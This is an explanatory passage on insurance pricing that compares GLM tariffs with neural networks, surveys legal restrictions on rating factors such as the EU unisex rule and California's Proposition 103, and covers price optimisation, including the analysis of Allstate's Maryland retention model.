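# Restricting the Inputs of Insurance Pricing Models for Explainability and Anti-Discrimination Law

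## How an insurance price is calculated and where a neural network enters

An insurance pricing model uses facts about a customer to estimate what that customer's claims will cost. For a motor policy, the facts might be the driver's age, the car and the address. The standard tool is the generalised linear model, or GLM, which actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices) can print as a table of multipliers. Insurers increasingly train neural networks for the same job. For both kinds of model, the law and supervisors prohibit the use of some facts, allow others only at a certain stage or in a certain form, and may require the insurer to explain how it calculated the price. An input restriction is a rule on which variables a pricing model may use, at which stage or in what form, whether a legislature wrote it or the insurer imposed it on itself.

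### From claims to a price

An insurer sells its product before it knows what the product will cost. It therefore starts from an expectation, the pure premium, which is the expected claims cost of a policy before expenses, profit and tax. Actuaries usually split the pure premium into two parts and multiply them:

pure premium = claim frequency × claim severity

Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of one claim. Exposure is the amount of cover the insurer provided. In motor insurance it is normally measured in years, so a car covered for six months counts as half a unit. For a French motor portfolio that many actuarial papers use, *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) lists 23,738 claims over 322,392 years of cover, a frequency of 7.36%.

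Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019) point out in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* that multiplying frequency by severity assumes the two are independent, and that other researchers have built models without that assumption. There is also much less data on severity than on frequency, because only policies with a claim provide data on severity. In *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023) used a version of the French portfolio with 668,897 records for frequency and 24,944 for severity.

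To get from the pure premium to the price, the insurer adds loadings for expenses and profit. Sahasrabuddhe, in *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives a simplified formula that ignores investment income:

price = (pure premium + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Fixed expenses, such as head-office costs, are an amount per policy. Sales commissions and premium taxes are a percentage of the price, so they go in the denominator with the profit margin.

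A rating factor is a fact about the customer, the insured object or the contract that changes the price. The sum insured is the amount the contract states as either the most the insurer will pay or the value covered. In home insurance, it can also be the unit of exposure, with the price quoted per thousand of cover.

### A motor tariff worked by hand

A GLM for claim frequency with a logarithmic link has this form for three rating factors:

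log μ = log v + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

Here μ is the expected number of claims, v is the exposure in years, and each x is a switch that equals 1 if the policy has a certain characteristic and 0 if it does not. (A factor with several levels, such as age bands, gets one switch for every level except a base level.) The fitting procedure estimates the β values from past claims. Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

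μ = v × e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × e^(β₃x₃)

So every characteristic multiplies the expected number of claims by its own fixed number, e^β, which actuaries call a relativity. *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating* (Goldburd, Khare and colleagues, 2020) describes multiplicative structures as the most common type in insurance pricing, partly because they are easy to implement.

Another chapter from the open textbook, *Risk Classification*, works through a real case with 7,483 motor policies from Singapore. These are some of the numbers in the resulting tariff, the table that lists the rating factors and what each does to the price:

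| Rating factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base frequency | | 0.167 |
| Sex | Female | 1.000 |
| | Male | 1.173 |
| Age of vehicle | 0–2 years | 1.000 |
| | 3–5 years | 0.843 |
| | 6–10 years | 0.553 |
| Age of policyholder (private cars only) | 26–35 | 0.917 |
| | 36–45 | 0.758 |
| | 56–65 | 1.102 |

The expected claim frequency for a 40-year-old man with a seven-year-old private car is the base frequency of 0.167 multiplied by 1.173 for his sex, 0.553 for the car's age and 0.758 for his own age. The result is 0.082 claims a year, or about one claim in twelve years.

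Suppose the average claim costs 3,000 and fixed expenses are 30 per policy. The man's pure premium is 0.082 × 3,000 = 246. With a variable expense rate of 25% and a profit rate of 6.1%, both from a worked example in *Premium Foundations*, his price is 276 ÷ 0.689, or about 401. A woman of the same age with the same car has an expected frequency of 0.070, a pure premium of 210 and a price of about 348. The model's multiplier for men is 1.173, but the man's price is only 15% higher because the fixed expenses are the same for both. Anyone trying to recover a relativity by comparing two quotes has to allow for the fixed expenses.

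The 1.173 may partly reflect the type of vehicle rather than a difference between men and women, because the Singapore data record the policyholder's sex only for private cars and the analysis entered all the unknown cases as male. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) notes that GLMs remain attractive for their transparency and ease of governance. Much of this appeal comes from the fact that a reader of the tariff can see a number like this one and ask about it.

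### The same inputs in a neural network

A feed-forward neural network starts from the same x values and also ends in one number. In between it computes new variables, called hidden units, each of which is a learned mixture of all the inputs. With one layer of hidden units h₁ to h_q, the model is:

h = σ(Wx + b)

log μ = log v + β₀ + w₁h₁ + … + w_q h_q

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. A deep network repeats the first line several times, feeding each layer's output into the next. The last line is a GLM with the hidden units in place of the rating factors. Holvoet and colleagues chose an exponential output to keep the logarithmic link that actuaries know.

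The hidden units allow the network to find interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Let x₁ be 1 for a driver under 25 and x₂ be 1 for a powerful car, with both 0 otherwise. A hidden unit can compute x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replace negative results with zero, so that it equals 1 for a young driver in a powerful car and 0 for everybody else. If training gives this unit a weight of 0.4 in the last line, the price for a young driver in a powerful car is multiplied by e^0.4, about 1.49, on top of the separate effects of youth and engine power. A GLM with only the two separate factors cannot represent this extra multiplier.

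An actuary can add the combination to a GLM by hand, as an extra switch, but someone has to think of it first. The motor portfolio in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) has 60 to 70 columns of rating factors. Sixty columns make 1,770 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three. Training a network means adjusting W until the hidden units pick out combinations that reduce the prediction error.

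An ordinary neural network doesn't give the insurer a table of each input's effect on the price, as a GLM does. In the GLM, the effect of being male is one number, the same for every customer. In the network, a change in one input passes through all the hidden units and mixes with the other inputs, so its effect on the price varies from customer to customer. The network also has far more parameters. In Richman's comparison, the GLM had about 600 and the largest plain network about 648,000. Because training starts from random values, a second run can end with quite different weights. Holvoet and colleagues trained every network three times for this reason, and Richman averaged the predictions of five networks.

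Printing the network's outputs instead of its weights would require a table of about 95 trillion rows for twenty rating factors with five levels each. The corresponding GLM tariff, without interactions, fits on a page or two.

### Measuring prediction error

To decide whether a network is worth this loss, insurers compare prediction errors on policies that the models did not see in training. For claim counts the usual measure is the Poisson deviance, named after the probability distribution that actuaries commonly assume for counts. For one policy with y observed claims and a prediction of μ it is:

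D = 2 × [ y × log(y ÷ μ) − (y − μ) ]

When there was no claim, the first term counts as zero and the formula reduces to 2μ. A lower value is better. The table compares the Singapore tariff with a flat rate of 0.10 claims a year on three invented policies. Policy A is the 40-year-old man from above. Policy B is the same man with half a year of cover. Policy C is a 60-year-old woman with a three-year-old vehicle that is not a private car, for whom the tariff gives 0.167 × 0.843 = 0.141.

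| Policy | Claims | Tariff: prediction | Tariff: deviance | Flat rate: prediction | Flat rate: deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| B | 0 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| C | 1 | 0.141 | 2.200 | 0.100 | 2.805 |
| Average | | | 0.815 | | 1.035 |

The tariff does better on all three, and most of its advantage comes from the one policy with a claim. Accidents are largely chance, so even a model that used every driver's true claim rate would have a deviance well above zero. This makes real differences between models look tiny. On about four million training records, Richman measured an average deviance of 0.29200 for the GLM and 0.29058 for the best plain network, an improvement of half a percent. Richman also estimated that the best models seem to be approaching a floor of 0.28749, though this value was fitted to one portfolio and is not a proven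 limit. The network closed almost a third of the gap between the GLM and that floor.

The network's advantage depends on the amount of data. When Richman trained on only 5% of the records, around 200,000, the GLM had the lower deviance. Holvoet and colleagues worked with four smaller public portfolios and found little reason to use a plain network. On the Australian and Belgian data, a statistical test did not show that it beat the GLM, and on the Norwegian data, which had just four input variables, it was worse. Their best frequency models combined a network with another machine-learning method. The evidence therefore mostly supports using networks at large insurers or in hybrid models.

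### The claims model, the final price and the supervisor

Everything so far concerns the model that predicts claims, but a separate step sets the price the customer sees. Richman lists what that step has to add to a frequency model: severity, bias corrections, expenses, margins, and the effects of competition and customer retention. Henckaerts and colleagues likewise assume that a pricing model is used only after marketing adjustments.

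An input restriction can apply to either stage, and a rule about one does not automatically cover the other. For example, an insurer might leave a customer's time with the company out of the claims model but still use it to raise the renewal price in the final step. Conversely, an insurer can train a network for its own information and charge prices from a simpler model. It can also follow Holvoet and colleagues, using the network's predictions to construct a GLM and then using the GLM's tariff table. In that second case, the network influences the tariff, although it does not directly produce any customer's price.

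Supervisors see how an insurer calculates prices mainly through its rate filing, the documents that give its rates, its rating rules and the evidence for them. According to *Premium Foundations*, three principles guide rate regulation: rates should be adequate to keep the insurer solvent, not excessive, and not unfairly discriminatory. Here, avoiding unfair discrimination means that price differences must reflect differences in expected claims and expenses. Such regulation is common for motor, home and health insurance and uncommon for life insurance and most commercial lines.

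The timing of the review varies by jurisdiction. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait until the supervisor agrees or a set period runs out. Under "file and use", it submits the documents and may apply the new rates at once or from a date it names. Under "use and file", it may submit them after it starts charging the new rates. Some jurisdictions require no filing and examine insurers' records from time to time. In mixed systems, a change that only follows recent claims experience can take effect on filing, while a change to the rating classes needs prior approval, so an insurer may face a stricter procedure for a new rating factor than for a general price rise. In the United States, many state regulators require insurers to file their rating models, and Richman warns that they may not accept large neural networks.

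## Kinds of legal limits on rating factors

Lawmakers and supervisors restrict rating factors in four main ways. They prohibit certain factors, permit only listed factors, limit how much a factor may affect prices, or allow a factor at one stage of the insurer's work and forbid it at another. A single jurisdiction can combine several of these, as California does for motor insurance. With a GLM, an actuary can usually comply by removing a row of the tariff or reducing its effect. A neural network has no such rows, and although deleting an input column formally satisfies a prohibition, some of the other limits rely on a table of multipliers.

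### Prohibited factors

The European Union's rule on sex is the best-known prohibition. Under Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113/EC, on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, the use of sex must not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits in new contracts. Article 5(2) let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared Article 5(2) invalid with effect from 21 December 2012. The case, *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, arose from a challenge to the Belgian law that relied on the exemption.

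The Court's reasoning does not depend on whether sex predicts claims. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the legislature had treated men and women as in comparable situations and had made equal treatment the purpose of the directive, and an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. The ruling therefore did not affect the use of age and disability, which EU law did not regulate in insurance at the time. A directive the Commission proposed in 2008 would have continued to allow insurers to use both, on the ground that, for instance, people of different ages are not in a comparable situation when they buy life insurance.

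The prohibition covers only new contracts, which the Commission defines by when the parties consent. An offer made before the deadline but accepted after it creates a new contract, whereas a policy that renews automatically because nobody gives notice is not a new contract. An insurer may therefore have to run a sex-based tariff for old contracts alongside a unisex tariff for new ones.

Michigan's 2019 reform of motor insurance bans a longer list of rating factors, namely sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, postal zone and credit score. Insurers there may still divide the state into other kinds of territory, so a policyholder's address can still affect the premium. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information in setting premiums, but does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

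To comply with a prohibition, an insurer deletes the prohibited factor's column before training the network. It also has to look for columns that contain the same fact in another form, such as a title (Mr or Mrs) or a purchased risk score that used sex as an input. The network may still be able to infer the deleted fact from other, permitted ones. The Commission accepts factors that correlate with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. For example, it accepts engine size in motor insurance but not the driver's own size or weight.

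### Permitted lists

A permitted list bans every rating factor that is not on it. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers in the American individual and small-group health markets may vary the premium for a given plan by only four factors: whether the plan covers an individual or a family, the rating area, age, and tobacco use. They may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times what they charge others. The customer's sex, medical history and past claims are not on the list, so insurers cannot use them to set the price.

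California permits only approved rating factors for private car insurance. The statute (FindLaw's text of January 2026) names three mandatory factors and lets the insurance commissioner add others that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Using any criterion without the commissioner's approval is unfair discrimination. A regulation under the statute, *Use of Rating Factors* in the California Code of Regulations, also bars factors outside the regulations and specifically prohibits the use of race, language, colour, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation and sexual orientation. Age is prohibited although years of driving experience is one of the three mandatory factors. *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* (Hunstad, 1995) describes years licensed as a close proxy for age.

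The choice between the two kinds of list matters most for new data. Suppose an insurer discovers that the time of day when people request a quote predicts their claims. Where the law only prohibits named factors, the insurer can normally start using the quote time and wait for an objection. In California, it would first have to persuade the commissioner to adopt the factor. Neural networks make this difference more important because they can improve predictions using inputs that no actuary would have thought to put in a tariff.

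A network complies with a permitted list if it receives only listed facts in the permitted form, which can be restrictive. The California Department of Insurance's *1996 Bands Manual* (1996) allows the customer's territory to affect the price only through two factors, the area's average claim frequency and average claim severity, each with at most ten bands. A network would therefore receive two numbers between 1 and 10 instead of coordinates, from which it could have learned a detailed risk map.

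Caps on how much a factor can change the premium need a further check. In a neural network, the ratio of the oldest adult's premium to the youngest's can differ between smokers and non-smokers or between areas, so the three-to-one cap on age has to hold for every combination of the other inputs. With four permitted factors, an insurer can compute all the combinations. But a health insurer has little reason to use a neural network in its tariff, because the federal rules also prescribe a standard age curve.

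### Limits on weight

California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires insurers to base motor premiums on three factors "in decreasing order of importance": the driver's safety record, the miles driven each year, and the years of driving experience. Any optional factors that the commissioner allows come after these. The proposition does not define "importance". In *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), the California Court of Appeal remarked that writing regulations to implement these provisions had been very difficult.

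Hunstad, then an analyst at the state's insurance department, describes two readings. On one of them, the ranking governs only the order of analysis: the actuary estimates the effect of the safety record first, removes the variation it explains, goes on to mileage, and so on. It would not matter how much each factor ended up changing anyone's premium. On the other reading, this change in premiums is exactly what the ranking is about. The regulations now impose both requirements. The California Code of Regulations' *Analysis of Rating Factors* prescribes the one-at-a-time procedure, and the California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights* defines a number for each factor and requires these numbers to fall in the legal order. For a multiplicative factor the number is:

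weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B

Rᵢ is the relativity of category i, R is the average relativity (scaled to equal 1), Eᵢ is the category's share of the exposure, and B is the base rate. The weight is the average distance between a customer's multiplier and 1, converted into money. The next table applies the formula to the mileage relativities in one of Hunstad's examples, using invented exposure shares.

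| Miles per year | Relativity | Share of exposure | Distance from 1 | Distance × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5,000 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5,001–8,000 | 0.75 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 8,001–12,000 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12,001–15,000 | 1.20 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 15,001 or more | 1.60 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 100% | | 0.20 |

With a base rate of $400, mileage has a weight of $80. Suppose years of driving experience has a weight of $60, and an optional factor divides the customers into two equal groups with relativities of 0.80 and 1.20. The optional factor's weight is 0.20 × 400 = $80, which is too much, because no optional factor may outweigh driving experience. The regulation gives a formula for shrinking it:

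new relativity = (initial relativity − average) × correction factor + average

A correction factor of 0.7 changes the relativities to 0.86 and 1.14 and the weight to $56. Customers whose claims would justify a 20% discount now get 14%. The regulation also lets the insurer instead leave the optional factor unchanged and stretch the relativities for driving experience until that factor's weight is high enough. Then new drivers pay more, and experienced drivers less, than their claims justify.

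The definition of weight affects how easily an insurer can manipulate it. Hunstad compared two definitions. The "Average Class" method takes the average step between neighbouring relativities, which for the mileage table is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.275. Hunstad warned that an insurer could manipulate this average by adding a category that contains almost nobody. If the insurer adds a sixth mileage band with a relativity of 3.00 and 0.1% of the exposure, the Average Class weight rises to 0.50, although hardly any customer's price has changed. The formula in the regulation multiplies by exposure, so the same band adds only about 0.002 to the weight before conversion into money.

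Hunstad's other candidate, "Single Omit", removes the factor from the calculation, recomputes every customer's premium and averages the absolute changes. If a customer pays $58.50 with a mileage discount and would pay $78.00 without it, the change is $19.50. The method needs no table of relativities, an apparent advantage for neural networks, but there is more than one way to remove an input from a trained network. An insurer could set it to a base value, average over its possible values or retrain without it, and each can give a different result.

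Interactions cause a deeper problem. Take two factors, A and B, each of which divides the customers in half, independently of the other. A network has learned these multipliers:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| A = 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The average multiplier is 1.00 whether A is 0 or 1, and the same is true of B. If the insurer uses these averages as relativities, the formula in the regulation gives both factors a weight of zero, even though together they move every customer's price by 20%. Single Omit, with averaging over the omitted factor, gives each factor a weight of 20% of the base rate, which adds up to twice their actual effect. An insurer could therefore report A as the least important factor in the model or as one of the most important, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

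The Californian rules do let insurers combine annual mileage with any of a short list of optional factors, as long as the factors comply with the ranking "when considered individually". The California Department of Insurance (2019) removed gender from that list. The test works for ordinary combinations, where each factor also has its own effect, but it would not catch a pair like A and B.

The procedure for estimating relativities is another obstacle to using a neural network, because the regulation requires an analysis of one factor at a time and training adjusts a network to all its inputs at once. A standard GLM has the same difficulty, since it also estimates all its factors together. The California Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Auto Class Plan Filing Instructions* (2011) recognise two sequential methods and accept another only if the insurer demonstrates that it is mathematically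 equivalent and produces the same results. An ordinary network could hardly meet that condition. A Californian insurer can still use one for research, for example to look for better mileage bands, but the tariff it files has to come from a sequential method.

### Limits on the stage of use

The unisex rule also illustrates the fourth kind of limit, because it restricts the use of a customer's sex only in setting individual prices. Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers may still collect and store this information and use it to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and monitor the mix of their portfolio, as long as no individual's premium differs as a result.

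An insurer with a unisex tariff needs such figures in practice. The 40-year-old man and woman in the Singapore example had pure premiums of 246 and 210. If 60% of an insurer's customers are like him and 40% like her, a common pure premium of 231.60 covers the claims. If the share of men then rises to 70%, the average cost rises to 235.20 and the insurer loses an average of 3.60 per policy. The insurer can anticipate this loss only if it knows the proportions of men and women among its customers and what each group costs.

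An insurer that uses neural networks can comply most simply by training two: one that includes sex, for reserves and portfolio forecasts, and one that excludes it, for quotes. The insurer must then make sure that the first network's output never enters the quoting system, for instance as a "segment cost" input. To test the final price, the insurer can change a customer's recorded sex and keep everything else the same; the price must not change. It is less clear whether an insurer may train a single network on data that includes sex and then average its effect out of the price. The guidelines allow sex in the calculation of premiums "at the aggregate level", and they leave the final interpretation of the directive to the Court.

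Life and health insurance need an exception to that test. The guidelines let medical underwriters consider sex when they assess another risk factor, because a family history of breast cancer, for example, implies a different risk for a woman than for a man. A GLM may therefore keep a multiplier for the combination of sex and family history, but not one for sex alone. A neural network mixes the two effects in its hidden units, so the insurer would have to design it to use sex only in combination with a medical finding, and then check that sex doesn't change the price for customers without one.

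Some stage limits also cover facts that are not protected attributes. For instance, bans on price optimisation restrict the final pricing step but not the claims model.

### Marital status and not-at-fault accidents

California has let insurers use marital status as an optional rating factor since 1996. A group of unmarried drivers sued in 2022 under the Unruh Act, a state civil rights law that has listed marital status since 2005. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled against them, two to one. As Egelko reported in *Car insurers can set higher rates for drivers who are unmarried*, the drivers did not dispute that married people have fewer accidents and file fewer claims. The majority held that the commissioner could approve the factor on that basis. The dissenting judge, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Court Upholds Lara's Endorsement Of Insurer Discrimination*, found nothing in the Unruh Act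 that excuses discrimination because it has actuarial support.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that supported the drivers, cites an April 2025 test in which the insurer GEICO quoted a 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for six months if single and $250.40 if married. Two months after winning the case, the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed to abolish the factor anyway. He called the practice outdated and argued that rates should reflect driving risk, in a statement accompanying the proposal that is reproduced in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). With a permitted list, the supervisor can make this sort of change quickly, because it can remove an optional factor by amending a regulation.

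Missouri's proposal of November 2026 would restrict only part of a rating factor, the driver's accident history. It would ban surcharges on drivers for accidents that were not their fault, and require actuarial justification for all motor rates by 2028 (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). An older rule, *Rate Increases* in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, already classes certain increases after not-at-fault claims as unfair discrimination. Deleting the claims column would be a poor way to comply, because it would also remove at-fault accidents, which remain a legitimate input. If the data contain only a total number of past claims, the insurer has to use the claim files to separate the two types, then train the network on the at-fault count.

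Both proposals move the lists towards the driver's own conduct. Missouri's second rule is a different kind of restriction because it requires evidence for every rate and does not single out any factor.

### The case for limits and the case for free classification

Insurers usually defend free classification with the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that each customer should pay only for their own risk. The opposing principle is solidarity, under which nobody should carry an unfair or disproportionate burden. According to *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021), people tend to favour actuarial fairness when they see a type of insurance as a commercial product, and solidarity when they see it as a social good, especially if the law makes it compulsory.

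The most common argument for a ban is that customers did not choose the trait. Drivers choose to buy a fast car, but they do not choose their race or their sex at birth. Lack of choice is at best one reason among several, though, because on its own it would justify banning far more factors than most legislatures want to ban, including age and cancer. Frees and Huang suggest that people may tolerate pricing by age because everyone pays less at some ages and more at others. That is plausible for motor insurance, but it would not justify charging more for a lifelong disability, which the Commission's guidelines treat in the same way as age.

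Past exclusion better explains why race and religion appear on so many lists. American insurers once refused to do business in districts with many Black residents, a practice called redlining. Pricing by skin colour would continue that history in a way that pricing by eye colour would not, even if both predicted claims equally well. An insurer can correctly reply that history does not change the expected cost, so a ban makes other customers pay the difference. Supporters of a ban generally accept this and argue that those customers ought to share the cost.

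Some bans protect useful activities. Frees and Huang report that people avoid taking part in genetic research because they fear a life insurer will turn them down, and that American laws bar insurers from penalising victims of domestic violence because the victims might otherwise not go to a doctor or the police. Such bans benefit people who never buy the policy in question, so comparing premiums with claims does not measure that benefit.

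Affordability is a weaker reason for banning particular factors. It is strongest where people must buy the insurance, as with motor cover in most places. But a ban moves money between risk groups rather than from rich to poor, so a low-paid driver in a low-risk group may end up paying more. Hunstad estimated that if one large Californian insurer dropped sex, marital status and age but kept years licensed, single men under 25 would pay 9% less on average for bodily injury cover, and married people under 25 would pay 11% more.

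The insurers' economic argument also starts from these cross-subsidies. At the common pure premium of 231.60, the woman in the example pays 21.60 more than her expected claims and the man pays 14.40 less. If half the women leave because the cover is no longer worth it to them, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to 237, and the insurer has to raise the price, which may drive out more women. This process, in which the lowest-risk customers leave first and the price then rises, is called adverse selection.

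How serious this is depends on whether the women can avoid the higher price. If only one insurer gave up the factor, they would move to a competitor that still charged 210. A legal ban binds all the competitors, so the women could only avoid the price by buying less insurance or none. The argument is much stronger for life insurance and annuities, where this is easy, than for compulsory motor cover, where it is mostly illegal. Hunstad cites a 1993 estimate by Harrington that limits on motor rating factors would cause a small direct loss of efficiency. Harrington expected larger indirect costs from distorted incentives in claim settlement and in legislation to control claims.

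A ban on a factor also gives insurers a reason to select customers by other means. Under the unisex tariff, insurers make a profit on every woman and on no man. The Commission's guidelines let them aim advertising at one sex, though they may not normally refuse to sell to the other. Hunstad quotes Wortham's 1986 reply that competition for good risks has little public value because it distracts insurers from cutting overheads and improving service. That objection also applies when insurers may classify freely, since a better model then mainly helps an insurer leave expensive customers to its rivals.

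## Rules against pricing on the premium a customer already pays

An insurer knows the premium each existing customer has already accepted. That premium contains some information about risk, because an earlier model calculated it from rating factors. It also helps the insurer predict how much more the customer would pay before leaving. Several supervisors try to keep this prediction out of prices, through rules that mostly apply to the final pricing step.

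### How a past price gets into a model

Thomas (2012), in *Non-Risk Price Discrimination in Insurance*, sets out why the information is valuable. Let c be the expected cost of a policy and r(p) the probability that the customer accepts a price of p. The expected profit from the offer is:

r(p) × (p − c)

A higher price earns more if the customer accepts, but makes acceptance less likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most profitable price:

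p = c ÷ (1 + 1/e)

Here e is the price elasticity, the percentage change in the probability of acceptance when the price rises by 1%. Suppose two customers each cost 300. If e is −5 for the first, the best price is 300 ÷ 0.8 = 375. If e is −3 for the second, the best price is 300 ÷ 0.667 = 450. The second customer's price is 75 higher because they are less sensitive to price, not because of claims. Thomas notes that in practice insurers usually optimise the whole portfolio at once and add constraints, such as a maximum change from existing rates.

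The insurer needs an estimate of e, and the most direct source is the customer's current premium. Suppose the claims model gives two customers the same expected cost of 300, but one now pays 350 and the other 450. The second customer has probably accepted a larger mark-up, but the extra 100 could also reflect a real risk that the new data omit, such as an underwriter's old note about a thatched roof. A network that receives the current premium as an input will use whatever predictive information it contains, and training does not separate the two explanations.

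Years with the insurer, or tenure, has a similar double meaning. Long-standing motor insurance customers are lower risks on average, partly because they have more driving experience, according to *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, a 2025 study by Chan, Maxwell and other economists at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Tenure would therefore tend to lower the price in a claims model, but it can raise the price in the final pricing step because most people who have renewed nine times don't compare offers.

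An insurer can use a rival's quote as a second estimate of the risk and to estimate the price at which the customer would leave. If a policy costs 300 and the cheapest rival asks 420, the insurer can charge 410 and probably keep the customer, which it couldn't do if the rival asked 340.

The fourth route, which needs no suspicious input, is to train a network to reproduce past premiums instead of predicting claims. An insurer might do this because claims are rare and erratic, whereas every policy has a premium. The network learns the old mark-ups together with the risk. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023), new home insurance customers in Ireland paid on average 0.89 times the technical premium, the insurer's own estimate of what a policy costs, in 2017–2019. Customers of nine years or more paid 1.35 times theirs. A network trained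 on those prices would set premiums about 50% higher for long-standing customers than for new ones with the same expected cost. Even without tenure as an input, it could attach part of the mark-up to age or any other characteristic that long-standing customers share.

### Price optimisation and the NAIC's white paper

Price optimisation means adjusting a price according to how the customer is expected to react to it, rather than to expected cost. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance supervisors, studied the practice and found no generally accepted definition. Its *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) instead distinguishes three forms, following the consultancy Towers Watson.

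In ratebook optimisation, the insurer keeps its existing rating factors and changes their multipliers. For example, if claims justify a multiplier of 0.80 for drivers over 60, but a demand model predicts that few of them would leave at 0.88, the insurer uses 0.88. In individual optimisation, the insurer builds the price of each policy directly from that policy's cost and expected demand. The NAIC believed this was more common in American retail and in other countries' insurance markets. In hybrid optimisation, the insurer keeps its cost-based tariff and adds a rating factor calculated from a demand model.

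The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, told the NAIC that ratebook optimisation never leads to different premiums for customers with the same risk profile. This is true almost by definition, because the white paper defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics in the insurer's rating plan. In the example, all the drivers over 60 have the same multiplier, but they all pay 10% more than their claims justify.

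The NAIC recommended that states treat at least four practices as unfairly discriminatory:

- using price elasticity of demand
- using a customer's propensity to shop for insurance
- adjusting prices for retention (the likelihood that a customer stays) at an individual level
- using a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

Each state decides for itself whether to adopt these recommendations. Maryland had already acted in October 2014, and by 2020 at least 18 states and Washington, D.C. had publicly prohibited price optimisation.

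The American Academy of Actuaries objected to the list in a letter to the NAIC. The NAIC appeared to tolerate retention adjustments for groups while rejecting any use of elasticity. But the Academy argued that an insurer that limits its increases to 20% normally chooses that limit by considering how many customers a larger increase would drive away, which is a judgement about elasticity. The insurer also applies the limit policy by policy, so even a uniform rule works "at an individual level". The Academy proposed forbidding only adjustments based on individual policyholders' characteristics. The NAIC adopted the paper in April 2016 with the original list.

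The Academy was right about the wording. Read literally, the list would rule out an ordinary cap on premium increases, which the same white paper accepts a few paragraphs earlier. The weakness of the Academy's own version is that it would let insurers consider elasticity for a whole class or territory, and so would permit the 0.88 for drivers over 60.

### Allstate's retention model in Maryland

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest American motor insurers, asked Maryland to approve a scheme that fits the description of hybrid optimisation. Its new risk model gave many customers a premium far from the one they were paying. To avoid charging the new premiums at once, Allstate proposed to adjust each policy with an extra factor called Complementary Group Rating, based partly on "retention models" that estimated how likely a customer was to stay after a price change. The inputs to these models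 included the number of vehicles and the age of the youngest driver. The factor ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823, and the table of its values was 1,101 pages long.

When Maryland's regulators asked for more detail, Allstate supplied the prices of 92,792 individual policies. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found the data in a public database and analysed them with Consumer Reports magazine in 2020. Each record contained three six-month premiums: the current one, the "indicated" one from the new risk model, and the "selected" one that Allstate proposed to charge. The journalists dropped 70 policies whose postal areas they could not match to census data.

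They began with a linear regression, which gave this equation:

selected = −34.51 + 0.94 × current + 0.12 × indicated

The equation accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the proposed prices. Each additional dollar of current premium was associated with 94 cents more in the proposed price, and each additional dollar of risk-based premium with only 12 cents more. Any scheme that changes prices gradually would give a similar result, so the equation alone is weak evidence. The policies it fitted badly were more informative. When The Markup plotted the errors, it found a separate group of policies with increases of more than 9.5%.

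| Proposed change | Policies | Limits of the change | Compared with the new risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or none | 48,700 | At most −0.5% | Median reduction due $150.04, median offered $1.92 |
| Small increase | 42,191 | Up to about +5% | Median increase due 21.8% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | +9.5% to +20% | Every customer already paid at least $1,883.97 |

The journalists then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. Its inputs included the current premium, the gap between the indicated and current premiums, and the age and sex of the oldest driver. With three levels of questions, it put 99.69% of the test policies in the right group. Much of that accuracy was easy to achieve, because the gap alone almost separates the decreases from the increases. Finding 356 of the 366 large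 increases was more impressive. These went to customers who paid more than $1,883.97 and were due an increase of at least $381. The thresholds were slightly inexact, since 200 policies met both conditions but had increases of only about 5%.

Two hypothetical drivers, each with an indicated premium of $2,400, illustrate the effect of the thresholds. One now pays $1,800, which is below the threshold, so the increase is limited to 5.02% and the proposed price is at most $1,890. The other pays $2,000 and is due a $400 increase, so the price can rise by 20%, to $2,400. The gap between their premiums can therefore grow from $200 to as much as $510, although the new model gives both the same indicated premium.

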